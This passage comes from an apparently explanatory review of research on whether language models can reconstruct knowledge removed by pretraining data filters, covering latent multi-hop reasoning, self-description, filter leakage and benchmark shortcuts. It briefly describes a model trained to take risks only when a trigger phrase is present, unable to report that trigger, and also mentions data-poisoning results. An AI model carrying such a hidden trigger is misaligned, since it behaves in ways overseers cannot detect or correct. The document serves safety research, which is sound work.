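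The experiments also partly replicate the 2024 results on an open model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. When LoRA adjusted all the layers, the model learned almost nothing it could use outside the training task about the hidden cities and functions. When LoRA adjusted a single well-chosen layer, accuracy was high for functions and modest for cities, probably because the smaller change left less room for overfitting. Because the effect depends on which layer is adjusted, it is hard to extrapolate to pretraining, which adjusts every layer on far more varied text.

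If the hypothesis is right, the city experiment is an imperfect model of data filtering, because Paris was already in the weights and training attached a new name to it. A filtered model may have no representation of the withheld subject. In that case it would have to build one from concepts it does have, as the models presumably did with x + 883, which combines the familiar ideas of addition and a number.

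*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied a second mechanism, in which models learn a general rule from a few examples. The researchers fine-tuned five open models on facts about fictitious people. For a fifth of the people, the data gave both a city and a language, such as living in Paris and speaking French. For the rest, the data gave only the city, and the models were tested on the language. The score was the correct language's rank among ten candidates, with 0 meaning first place. Each model's average rank was between 0 and 0.13.

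The models also learned rules that Huang and colleagues made up, for example that people from a certain country write code in Java. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and invented rule, the answer that fitted the rule ranked better than 2, the average for random guessing among the five answers of the right type. As few as four people per rule could be enough for a model to learn it.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer model, for which they proved that ordinary training leads towards weight matrices with a small nuclear norm. A matrix can be broken down into separate patterns, and its nuclear norm is the sum of their strengths. Storing "lives in Paris" and "speaks French" as one shared pattern gives a smaller norm than storing them separately. When the model learns that a new person lives in Paris, the shared pattern therefore leads it to infer that the person speaks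 French. The same happens when the paired facts are unrelated, so reconstructed knowledge may be false, as some of Mendeleev's predictions were.

### Describing a trained habit

The hidden value can also be a fact about the model itself. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make certain kinds of choices and then asked them about their tendencies. One model learned always to take the riskier of two lotteries, from examples that never called the choices risky, and it described itself as "risk-seeking". Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that nothing in the training data had stated this. The description must therefore have come from the choices.

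In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models from Google and Alibaba. They used the smallest possible form of LoRA, which adds a single direction in one layer. The models described their trained habit correctly in all answers about risk and in 85 percent of answers about whether they wrote insecure code. In a game where the model had to get the user to say a secret word without saying it itself, 66 percent of answers were correct for one word and 56 percent for another. A much larger LoRA across all layers did about equally well on the first two experiments and somewhat better on the game. The directions for risk and insecure code were unrelated, so the models had learned separate facts about themselves rather than a general ability to observe their own behaviour.

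A tendency to take risks is a simple thing to infer. Plunkett and colleagues tried something with more parts. They invented 100 characters, each of whom shops for one kind of thing: their Macbeth buys flats, their Thor refrigerators. Each character gives five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, random weights w₁ to w₅ between −100 and 100, and chooses the option with the higher total

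w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where a₁ to a₅ are the option's scores on the attributes. GPT-4o trained on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, and never saw the weights.

The trained model's choices correlated at 0.84 with the hidden weights. When asked how heavily it weighed each attribute, it gave numbers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights it was actually using, up from 0.10 before training. Because the weights were random, the model could not have guessed them from what most people want in a flat. After additional training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 for the other half.

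This is better evidence for reconstruction than the city experiment, because each hidden set of five numbers was new. It also shows how much accuracy is lost when a model states a value rather than using it. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for only about 29 percent of the variation in the weights.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such reports come at least partly from introspection, meaning that the model has some access to its own internal states. But Plunkett and colleagues leave open a simpler possibility, that training a model to take risks also trains it to call itself a risk-taker. The difference hardly matters for data filtering, because either way the model states something that its training data only implied.

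The more important question is whether the effect holds outside narrow fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only if a trigger phrase was present, it learned the behaviour almost perfectly but could not report that it had a trigger. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models in general use do not know how their behaviour differs from that of other models, though it allows that fine-tuning might teach them this. These models are trained on much more varied data than a few thousand examples of a single behaviour.

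### Explaining an observation from stored facts

In the experiments described so far, the evidence is in the training data. A user may also give evidence in the prompt and ask what explains it, as a patient does with symptoms. Inferring the most likely explanation of an observation is called abduction. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether models can do this using facts they learned in training.

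Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and its smaller version on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in one of these styles, presented as the model's own earlier answers, and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o became more likely to answer "Pangolin" after seeing replies in German. It mostly failed on the other two, and seeing replies with words that begin with vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". The smaller model did poorly on all three.

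In a second experiment, GPT-4o was trained in stages on answers with increasingly more words beginning with vowels. A model that had first learned the description of Axolotl picked up the habit more strongly than one that had not. So learning a description can make later learning easier, even when the model fails to name what it is learning.

The training data stated every fact about the chatbots, and the model only had to match a description to an example. It did this for just one chatbot in three, which is a poor sign for harder cases where the explanation is missing from the data. However, many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and neither of these models could.

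### Sparse evidence and knowledge with many parts

Treutlein and colleagues doubted that 2024 models could do anything similar in a setting that matters for safety. Their training sets contained only evidence about a few hidden values, in a uniform format, with thousands of examples for each value. In pretraining, the hints about any one fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents, in different formats and often without a common name to connect them. The researchers note that the variety of pretraining data might also help, for instance by showing the same fact from several angles, but they did not test this.

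A dangerous capability also usually requires more than one fact. Suppose a model infers each of the four steps of the wool-dyeing recipe correctly 56 percent of the time, the rate at which GPT-3.5 named the hidden cities, and that its errors are independent. It would get the whole recipe right about 10 percent of the time, and a ten-step recipe 0.3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, the rate reached on Parity Learning, those figures rise to 41 and 11 percent. Small improvements in per-step reliability therefore make a large difference to long procedures.

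*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) is the closest test in pretraining itself. People who learn that robins have a certain kind of bone expect sparrows to have it too, and are less sure about whales. The study tested whether models learn to make the same kind of inference from a classification that no text states. The researchers invented eight creatures with meaningless names and arranged them in a family tree, in which close relatives share more properties. They then mixed sentences stating which creature has which property into the ordinary pretraining text of partly trained open models. These sentences made up about 2 to 4 percent of tokens.

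One property appeared in the text with only one creature, never with its closest relative. The test was whether the model would nevertheless consider it likelier for that relative than properties seen only in more distant creatures. The measure was

log p(close relative's property) − average log p(distant creatures' properties),

which is above zero if the model has grouped the creatures correctly. It was, in both model families. When the researchers removed the shared properties, which were the only clue to the tree, the difference disappeared. They could also recover the tree from the models' activations, perfectly for one model and almost perfectly for another.

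This resembles the data left by a filter that removes every statement about sparrows' bones but keeps those about robins. Such data can lead a model to expect the missing fact without special fine-tuning. But the result is a shift in probability, which is much weaker than a statement a user could rely on. The evidence was also more concentrated than its small share of tokens suggests, because every training batch for 5,000 steps contained four passages about the same eight creatures.

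Two trends in the study suggest opposite results for large commercial models. Models trained on more ordinary text beforehand made the inference more strongly, but with the same amount of data, larger models made it less strongly than smaller ones, across sizes from 70 million to 7 billion weights. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that a larger model memorises the individual facts so quickly that it gains little by grouping them. The size trend conflicts with GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, though those two models may differ in much more than size. The grouping also faded once the evidence stopped appearing, so the effect of a hint that occurs only rarely in pretraining might fade before it can combine with the next one.

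Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, used real knowledge instead of invented creatures. They took 70 relations that models already know something about, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random animal, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned 11 open models on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and tested them on others. If a model that learned to answer "crab" for Paris has inferred the unstated rule, it should also answer "crab" for Munich.

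Success varied widely between relations. The best predictor was how well a linear probe could read the original answer, here the continent, from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across relations, this measure correlated with success at 0.87 to 0.92 in every model. The model's ability to recall the original fact predicted success less well, at 0.63 to 0.74. Much of this correlation arose because facts that are easy to recall also tend to be easy for a probe to read. Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if a model can build new knowledge on them and "inert" if it can only repeat them.

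Developers therefore cannot use an ordinary exam to find out which retained facts could support reconstruction. A model may correctly answer a question about general biology but still be unable to infer anything new from that fact in training. The opposite risk is that facts with a clear linear structure support inferences that nobody planned for. In these experiments, though, the models already knew the grouping that the new rule depended on. Filtering out a whole subject may also remove the groupings, and testing whether a model can rebuild them requires a filtered pretraining run.

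## Combining separately learned facts without written steps

A model may learn the premises of a missing conclusion from different documents and combine them only when a question needs both. Researchers call this multi-hop reasoning, where each hop recalls one fact. Evans gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. One document gives Swift's birth year as 1989, and another names Camilo José Cela as that year's winner. Few documents would mention both people, so a model that answers correctly has probably combined the two facts.

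A model that can write out its steps writes "1989" first, then reads it back and recalls the winner. Without written steps, it has to do both recalls in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. The layers run in a fixed order, each working on the output of the one before. Some layer has to turn "Taylor Swift" and "born" into an internal representation of 1989, and a later layer has to use that representation to recall the winner. If the winners are stored in an earlier layer than the birth year, that layer has already run by the time 1989 is available.

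Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, located this intermediate result in a small model trained on artificial facts. They copied the activations from a middle layer while the model processed one question and pasted them into the same place while it processed another. The model then applied the second question's final step to the first question's intermediate result. This is like pasting "1989" into a question about the best film of the year Einstein died and getting the best film of 1989.

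### The Reversal Curse and the two-hop experiments

Combining facts in a chain requires recalling each one in a particular direction. If a text says that a gland makes a hormone, a question that starts from the hormone requires recalling the fact in reverse. Early models often could not do this. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious celebrities, with 30 wordings of each. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest version gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. When the training sentences put the name first, the model could supply the description half of the time but never the name, and it gave the correct name no higher a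 probability than a random one.

Real facts showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79 percent of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, it identified the famous child in only 33 percent of these pairs. Models could answer in both directions when the fact was in the prompt, so the problem was in how training had stored it.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance on reversed questions by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact. They explain that more data alone does not solve the problem because many facts are so rare that even trillions of tokens may not include them in both orders. Filtering could make this worse for facts close to a withheld domain by removing some of their mentions.

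In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), originally titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested whether models could join two facts. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, to teach the models to join facts. For the other 243, it included only the individual facts, in separate documents.

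The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, its smaller version and two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. All four recalled the single facts and could usually answer the 243 new questions combining them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The open models assigned the correct answers about the same probability as answers shuffled at random between questions.

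Storing the facts in the wrong layers could not fully explain this failure. If the facts were in random layers, about half of the pairs would have been in a usable order, and accuracy should have been around 50 percent. The researchers also trained the first fact of each pair into lower layers and the second into higher ones, but the model still failed. Training it to represent the intermediate person in a middle layer did not help either.

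Llama 3, the 8-billion-weight model, did better when both facts were in the same training document, answering some combined questions correctly. It also answered some without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples. However, accuracy in the same-document test fell to chance when facts about ten other couples separated the two sentences. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a document containing "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" teaches the model to associate Russ directly with Showing, without going through Hay. Such a document also comes close to stating the conclusion, so a filter might catch it. Facts in separate documents are harder to filter, but these models failed to combine them without written steps.

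Models did better when the second fact was real. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 facts about fictitious people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on pretraining for facts about the language. The model recalled the new facts more than 99 percent of the time and the pretraining facts about 65 percent of the time. Without written steps, it correctly answered about 20 percent of the questions that required both. No document could have linked the fictitious people to the answers, so the result is clear evidence that the model combined separately learned facts.

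### How models learn to join facts

Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest why real facts worked better. They trained small models from scratch on single facts and two-step questions, and the models learned in three stages. They first memorised the training data. Next, they could answer new two-step questions made from facts that had appeared in other two-step questions. Much later, they could also use a fact they had seen only on its own as the first step, but they never learned to use such a fact as the second.

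To check this, Ye and colleagues trained models on questions that never used certain facts in second place. The models consistently failed when a new question needed one of those facts in second place, even if they had used the same fact in first place. The more often a fact had come second in training, the sooner the models could use it there in new questions. The invented birthplace facts in the 243 test pairs had never come second in a training question, but pretraining text may well have used real facts about Scala that way.

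During the memorisation stage, the researchers could already read the intermediate result from the models' activations in 92 percent of cases, although the models could not yet answer new two-step questions. So finding a fact with a probe does not establish that a model can reason with it.

Karmim and colleagues found a similar limit with facts written in ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2 models on their biographies. The models recalled 97 percent of single facts but answered only 1 percent of questions such as when someone's friend was born. They then added text that combined two facts about some of the people. In the best of nine versions, accuracy on new questions about those people rose to 76 percent, but for everyone else it stayed at 1 percent. Text that always named the intermediate person did not help unless the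 models also saw examples that left this person out. The models still almost never answered three-step questions correctly, even about people covered by the added text.

A filter is especially likely to remove documents that combine two facts about a withheld domain, so a filtered model may learn both facts but have no practice using them together. This protection is only partial, because Ye and colleagues' models could reuse a fact that had come second in a different chain. The last step in answering many ordinary health questions is a fact from general physiology, so a model can learn to use that fact without seeing the withheld combination.

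Longer chains are much harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on chains of two, three and four steps. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. Training on easier chains first reduced the data needed but did not eliminate the problem.

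### Longer chains in recent models

Large models trained on ordinary text now do much better, but a correct answer doesn't always show that a model combined the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and many documents mention her together with that country. A model could answer correctly from this association, or by guessing a common host, without knowing when she was born. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose first and last items may have appeared together in training.

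In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) avoided most shortcuts by linking unrelated facts through numbers. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. A three-step question might go from a poet's age at death to the US state that was that number to join the union, and then to the state's flower. A model that always gave the most common answer would score less than 5 percent.

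| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which contained nothing relevant but gave the model more tokens over which to compute before answering. On questions that required combining four facts, every model scored at or near chance. Google provides no way to turn off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt marked any response that included it as wrong. He estimates a slightly under 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the Gemini scores.

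Combining facts side by side was easier than chaining them. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. His test question was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

Greenblatt also put tables of the relevant facts in Opus 4.5's prompt. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model followed two-step and three-step chains perfectly and four-step chains more than 75 percent of the time. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from retrieving facts from the weights in a form that the next step can use.

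OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...* (2026), compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 newly written prompts. Four of these were versions of one question that used progressively longer chains of facts to identify the same city. The model then had to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number.

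| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same capital and river, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The study is small, with 20 to 50 attempts per prompt. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a separate test of up to ten chained look-ups, where GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent. Given Subramani's results, this score does not show that Astra can chain ten facts recalled from training.

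Part of the improvement may come from Astra's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that the model uses recurrent depth, in which a computation passes through some of the same layers more than once. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of this technique and criticised the original report for causing undue alarm. Subramani suggests looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. If so, looping would help with facts stored in the wrong order, since the computation could return to a layer it had already passed.

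### The probability of completing a chain

Suppose a model recalls each fact with probability p and joins each fact to the next with probability c. A chain of k facts needs k recalls and k − 1 joins, so its probability of success is

pᵏ × cᵏ⁻¹.

The experiments give rough values for c. In the test with Scala, Llama 3 recalled the two facts with probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.65 and answered 20 percent of the combined questions correctly, so c was about 0.3. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7 percent of the single facts in the number-based questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-fact questions correctly, so if it recalls the single facts as well as Opus 4.5 does, its c is about 0.6.

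| | p | c | Two facts | Six facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak recall and joining | 0.65 | 0.3 | 13% | 0.02% |
| Similar to Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 0.997 | 0.6 | 60% | 8% |
| Hypothetical stronger model | 0.997 | 0.95 | 94% | 76% |

Even with nearly perfect recall, a model with c = 0.6 rarely completes a six-fact chain. Raising c to 0.95 makes success about ten times as likely.

The formula assumes that success at one step does not change the probability of success at another, and it uses the same p and c throughout. For Gemini 3 Pro, it predicts 36 percent on three facts, close to the 34 percent that Greenblatt measured. But it predicts 22 percent on four facts, where the model was near chance. The model may run out of layers on long chains, which would make later joins less reliable than earlier ones.

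Differences between subjects can have the opposite effect. Suppose c is 1 for half the chains and 0.2 for the other half, so the average is still 0.6. With p at 0.997, the model would complete about 49 percent of six-fact chains instead of 8 percent. An average over many subjects can therefore hide a few in which the model is very reliable.

A practical procedure is harder to work out than a trivia chain of the same length. The question about Taylor Swift specifies the route, from a person to a year to a prize. Someone who wants to dye wool specifies only the goal, so the model has to work out which facts are relevant. If it has ten plausible facts to choose from at each of five points, there are 100,000 possible routes. The steps may also depend on each other, for instance if the right temperature depends on both the mineral salt and the type of wool. One wrong step may ruin the wool even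 if the other five are correct.

However, a model that gives a procedure normally writes it down, and can read each step while working on the next. It then needs to combine facts without writing out its reasoning only within a single step, where two or three facts may be enough.

### What chaining can restore

A model can answer some questions by chaining facts, even when a filter has removed the answers from its training data. In Wu and colleagues' invented family, for example, a model could name Camila's child if it knew who her husband was and who his son was.

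Experiments on filtered models as small as those described earlier may underestimate models' ability to combine facts without written steps. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens and gave them a very simple two-step test. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then described each of three other people as born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. The best models, standard transformers with 8 billion weights, scored about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three years. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. A filtered model of this size could therefore fail to reconstruct a conclusion that a much larger model, trained on the same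 retained data, would reach.

A model that is better at chaining facts still cannot use a fact it lacks. If a filter removed every statement of Taylor Swift's birth year, a model could still infer the year during training from indirect evidence, such as her age in dated interviews. Without such evidence, it has no year to use in looking up the prize. It might still guess the winner, but p for the missing fact is zero, so the probability of reaching the answer through the chain is zero for any value of c.

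## Separating reconstruction from missed documents and lucky guessing

A filtered model may score above chance on the withheld domain because it reconstructed the knowledge, because it learned the answers from documents the filter missed, or because it can pass the test without the knowledge. A single test score can't distinguish these explanations.

### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose that 0.1 percent of a training set of 500 billion tokens, or 500 million tokens, belongs to the withheld domain. A filter that catches 98 percent of those tokens leaves 10 million, about as much text as 80 books. With ten times as much training data and the same rates, 100 million would remain.

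A rate of 98 percent is realistic. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged 98 percent of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, although fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. But about nine tenths of the relevant documents in that set were scientific papers, or versions of such papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams, so the list may miss more in other kinds of text, such as forum posts. If it flagged only 90 percent overall, 50 million tokens would remain in the example.

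GPT-2's French shows how much a model can learn from such remnants. OpenAI had removed non-English pages from the training data, and a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the roughly 40 gigabytes that remained. Translation systems trained without paired texts typically used about 500 times as much French. Given a few example translations in its prompt, GPT-2 still scored 11.5 out of 100 on French-to-English translation, measured by overlap with human translations. The best of those systems scored 33.5.

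From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. Translating into English requires recognising some French words and writing good English, which GPT-2 had learned thoroughly from the retained data. A little missed text can therefore add more ability when the model can learn the rest of the skill from what was kept. Rathi and Radford see this as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole pages.

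They also measured how much labelling errors matter. They started with the labels from their best token classifier, which disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. They then flipped a random share r of the labels, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. A flip spoils a correct label but repairs a wrong one, so the new error rate is

1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r.

Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 percent. At each noise level, Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with up to 521 million weights and calculated the compute slowdown, which is how many times more compute the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to match it on medical text. The slowdown fell steeply with the first added errors and levelled off at high error rates, so even a few errors may account for much of a filter's remaining weakness.

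Random label flips leave a small sample of documents on every medical topic. Real classifiers are more likely to miss particular kinds of text, so they could leave one topic almost intact and remove the others. If a filtered model's correct answers cluster in one narrow topic, it was therefore probably trained on documents about that topic that the classifier missed.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn the harmless subjects from the remaining data, though performance drops somewhat everywhere. However, lowering the threshold is an ambiguous diagnostic test because it removes missed documents and adjacent data together, so one cannot tell from a drop in the score which of them the model had been using.

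### Equivalent exposure

Researchers can avoid this problem by adding known amounts of withheld text to the training data and measuring how much the model learns from each amount. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), using children's stories in English and Spanish and treating Spanish as the withheld domain. They were testing an alternative to filtering in which the model trains on all the text. Training directs what the model learns from text labelled as Spanish into a small set of weights, which the researchers then delete. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled to find out how much the rest of the model learned from it.

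They measured this in four steps:

1. Train ordinary models on all the English stories plus rising amounts of Spanish.
2. Measure each model's prediction loss on Spanish stories kept out of training, and plot it against the number of Spanish tokens the model read.
3. Measure the loss of the model under study on the same stories.
4. Find the number of Spanish tokens at which the curve reaches that loss, interpolating between the two nearest ordinary models.

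That number is the model's equivalent exposure. In one run, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of the two numbers leakage, which was about 0.007 here. For their largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, while smaller models leaked more.

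Ordinary filtering always has a leakage of 1, because a filtered model trained on 10 million missed tokens is the same as an ordinary model trained on 10 million tokens of the withheld domain. Shilov and colleagues also cite data-poisoning research in which the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed documents behave similarly, larger models will need more accurate filters.

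The curve cannot measure reconstruction in this form. Its starting point is the never-exposed model, which saw no Spanish and whose loss already reflects anything it inferred from the English stories. Because the curve starts there, that model's equivalent exposure is zero by definition, however much it has reconstructed.

To measure what adjacent data contribute, researchers would have to leave those data out of the ordinary models' training text. If medicine is withheld and biology is adjacent, they could train ordinary models on general text without biology, add a different amount of medical text for each, and plot loss against that amount. They would then find where a model trained on biology but no medicine falls on this curve. Every model would train on the same total amount of text. The following losses are invented for illustration.

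| Medical tokens added to general text | Loss on medical text (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 million | 3.7 |
| 10 million | 3.3 |
| 100 million | 2.8 |

Suppose the model trained on biology has a loss of 3.5. This is halfway between 3.7 and 3.3, so a straight line between those two points gives an equivalent exposure of 5.5 million tokens. If an audit finds about 1 million missed medical tokens in the biology texts, these would explain a loss of 3.7 but not the further drop to 3.5. Subtracting the effect of the missed text is only approximate, because the model may learn more from that text when it also knows biology, as GPT-2 did from French text in combination with its English. The estimate also depends on the method of interpolation. A logarithmic scale of tokens would give 3.2 million instead of 5.5 million, so the ordinary models need to be closely spaced.

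Two models with the same loss may also know different things. Biology texts teach a model words such as "artery" and the style of research articles, which lowers its loss on medical text without teaching it any medicine. A model that has read 5.5 million medical tokens may know drug doses that the model trained on biology does not. Drawing a separate curve for each kind of exam question would reveal such differences, if the models are large enough to answer the questions.

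A model that has rarely seen a word gives it a very low probability, which can inflate the loss. To partly correct for this in their main experiments, Shilov and colleagues fitted one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary after training, though they left these adjustments out when they calculated leakage. They also checked that a high average loss on biology did not come from a few extremely badly predicted tokens. Even so, they caution that loss may not reflect how well a model performs actual tasks.

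### Passing a test without the knowledge

Exam questions test for facts more directly, but a model can answer some of them without knowing the facts. On a long test, pure luck is easy to rule out, but systematic shortcuts are harder to exclude. With 868 questions and four options each, blind guessing typically scores within about 1.5 percentage points of 25 percent, so luck would almost never produce 34 percent.

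The correct answers in WMDP-Bio tend to be longer than the wrong ones, so choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. A question about dyeing could have the same flaw. It might ask what a mordant does and offer the options "cleans the wool", "softens the wool", "bleaches the wool" and "binds to both the dye and the fibre so that the colour survives washing". A reader who has never heard of mordants would probably choose the last.

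To find questions with such flaws, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the four answer options without the question. The models chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time. The researchers then removed the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models got right, leaving a "robust" set of 868.

The filtered models still scored about 34 or 35 percent on the robust set, compared with 43 percent for the unfiltered model. But the robust set also contains shortcuts. Of the roughly 696 questions that the best of the three guessing models answered correctly, 291 were in the robust set, giving it a score of 34 percent on that set. The other two scored about 29 and 27 percent. The filtered models could read the questions, yet they did little better than the best model that saw only the options.

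The comparison is rough. The guessing models were larger and knew more biology, which may have helped them recognise a plausible answer. But removing the questions that all three got right lowers their scores on the remainder more than it would lower another model's. A better control would be to give the filtered model only the answer options and compare that score with its score on the full questions.

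O'Brien and colleagues also made a cloze version of the test. They left out 197 questions that only make sense when the options appear together, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, and kept 1,076. The filtered models scored between 24 and 27 percent on these, about what blind guessing would give.

This suggests that their extra points on multiple choice came from comparing the options, but the cloze test is also less sensitive. The unfiltered model scored only 36 percent on it, so the test might not detect partial knowledge. A model that rules out one wrong option per question and guesses among the other three would score 33 percent on multiple choice. Knowledge of general biology might be enough to rule out that option, in which case the extra points would reflect a weak form of reconstruction. Together, the two tests make substantial hidden knowledge unlikely, but they can't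 show where the few extra points came from.

A test can also underestimate what a filtered model knows. If the filter removed many exam-like documents, the model might do badly because it is not used to multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their keyword list caught. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them remained roughly ten points.

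An attempt to strengthen the filter produced surprising evidence about shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a model false biology would leave it less capable than teaching it nothing. They had a language model rewrite about 24,000 papers from the withheld domain in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, while the other changed the text radically and repeatedly introduced high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last stage of pretraining.

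The false texts slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice tests when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on real papers. On the other tests, the false texts raised scores more often than they lowered them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biological concepts and so better at exploiting shortcuts. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that did not form a coherent false belief.

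The rewritten texts may still contain some true information, such as which terms belong together, so the result does not prove that the models learned nothing real. But false texts can serve as a control for reconstruction. If true biology texts raise a filtered model's score on medical questions, researchers can check whether false texts of the same length raise it as much. Only a gain beyond that would be evidence that the model inferred answers from the facts.

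### Experiments that separate the explanations

Researchers can test a filtered model on both derivable facts, such as gallium's density, and arbitrary ones, such as its name. If the model does well on derivable facts and no better than chance on arbitrary ones, inference is a likely explanation. If it also reproduces names, dates and catalogue numbers from the withheld domain, the filter has missed documents. Arbitrary facts may take more repetition to learn, so researchers should compare the model's results with those of ordinary models trained on small, known amounts of withheld text.

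Another approach is to widen the filter in steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. Each wider filter removed all the viral proteins that the narrower ones did, plus others. In models with 650 million weights, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but the extra loss on viral proteins, compared with an unfiltered model, rose only from 0.102 to 0.161 nats.

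Part of that rise is unrelated to reconstruction, because the wider filter also removed more of the protein families in the test. To detect reconstruction, researchers have to keep testing the innermost ring as they remove the outer ones. Maiwald and colleagues also found that narrower filters mostly affected the families they removed, which suggests that the models inferred little about one family from another.

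Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, using either a narrow or a wide filter. The narrow filter removed articles on biology, and the wide one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. An unfiltered model could match the narrowly filtered one on biology with 95 percent less compute, and the widely filtered one with 96 percent less. The adjacent articles had therefore taught this small model little biology, either by implication or through passages the narrow filter missed. Removing them did weaken the model on the adjacent subjects themselves, where an unfiltered model could match the narrowly filtered one with 7 percent less compute and the widely filtered one with 67 percent less.

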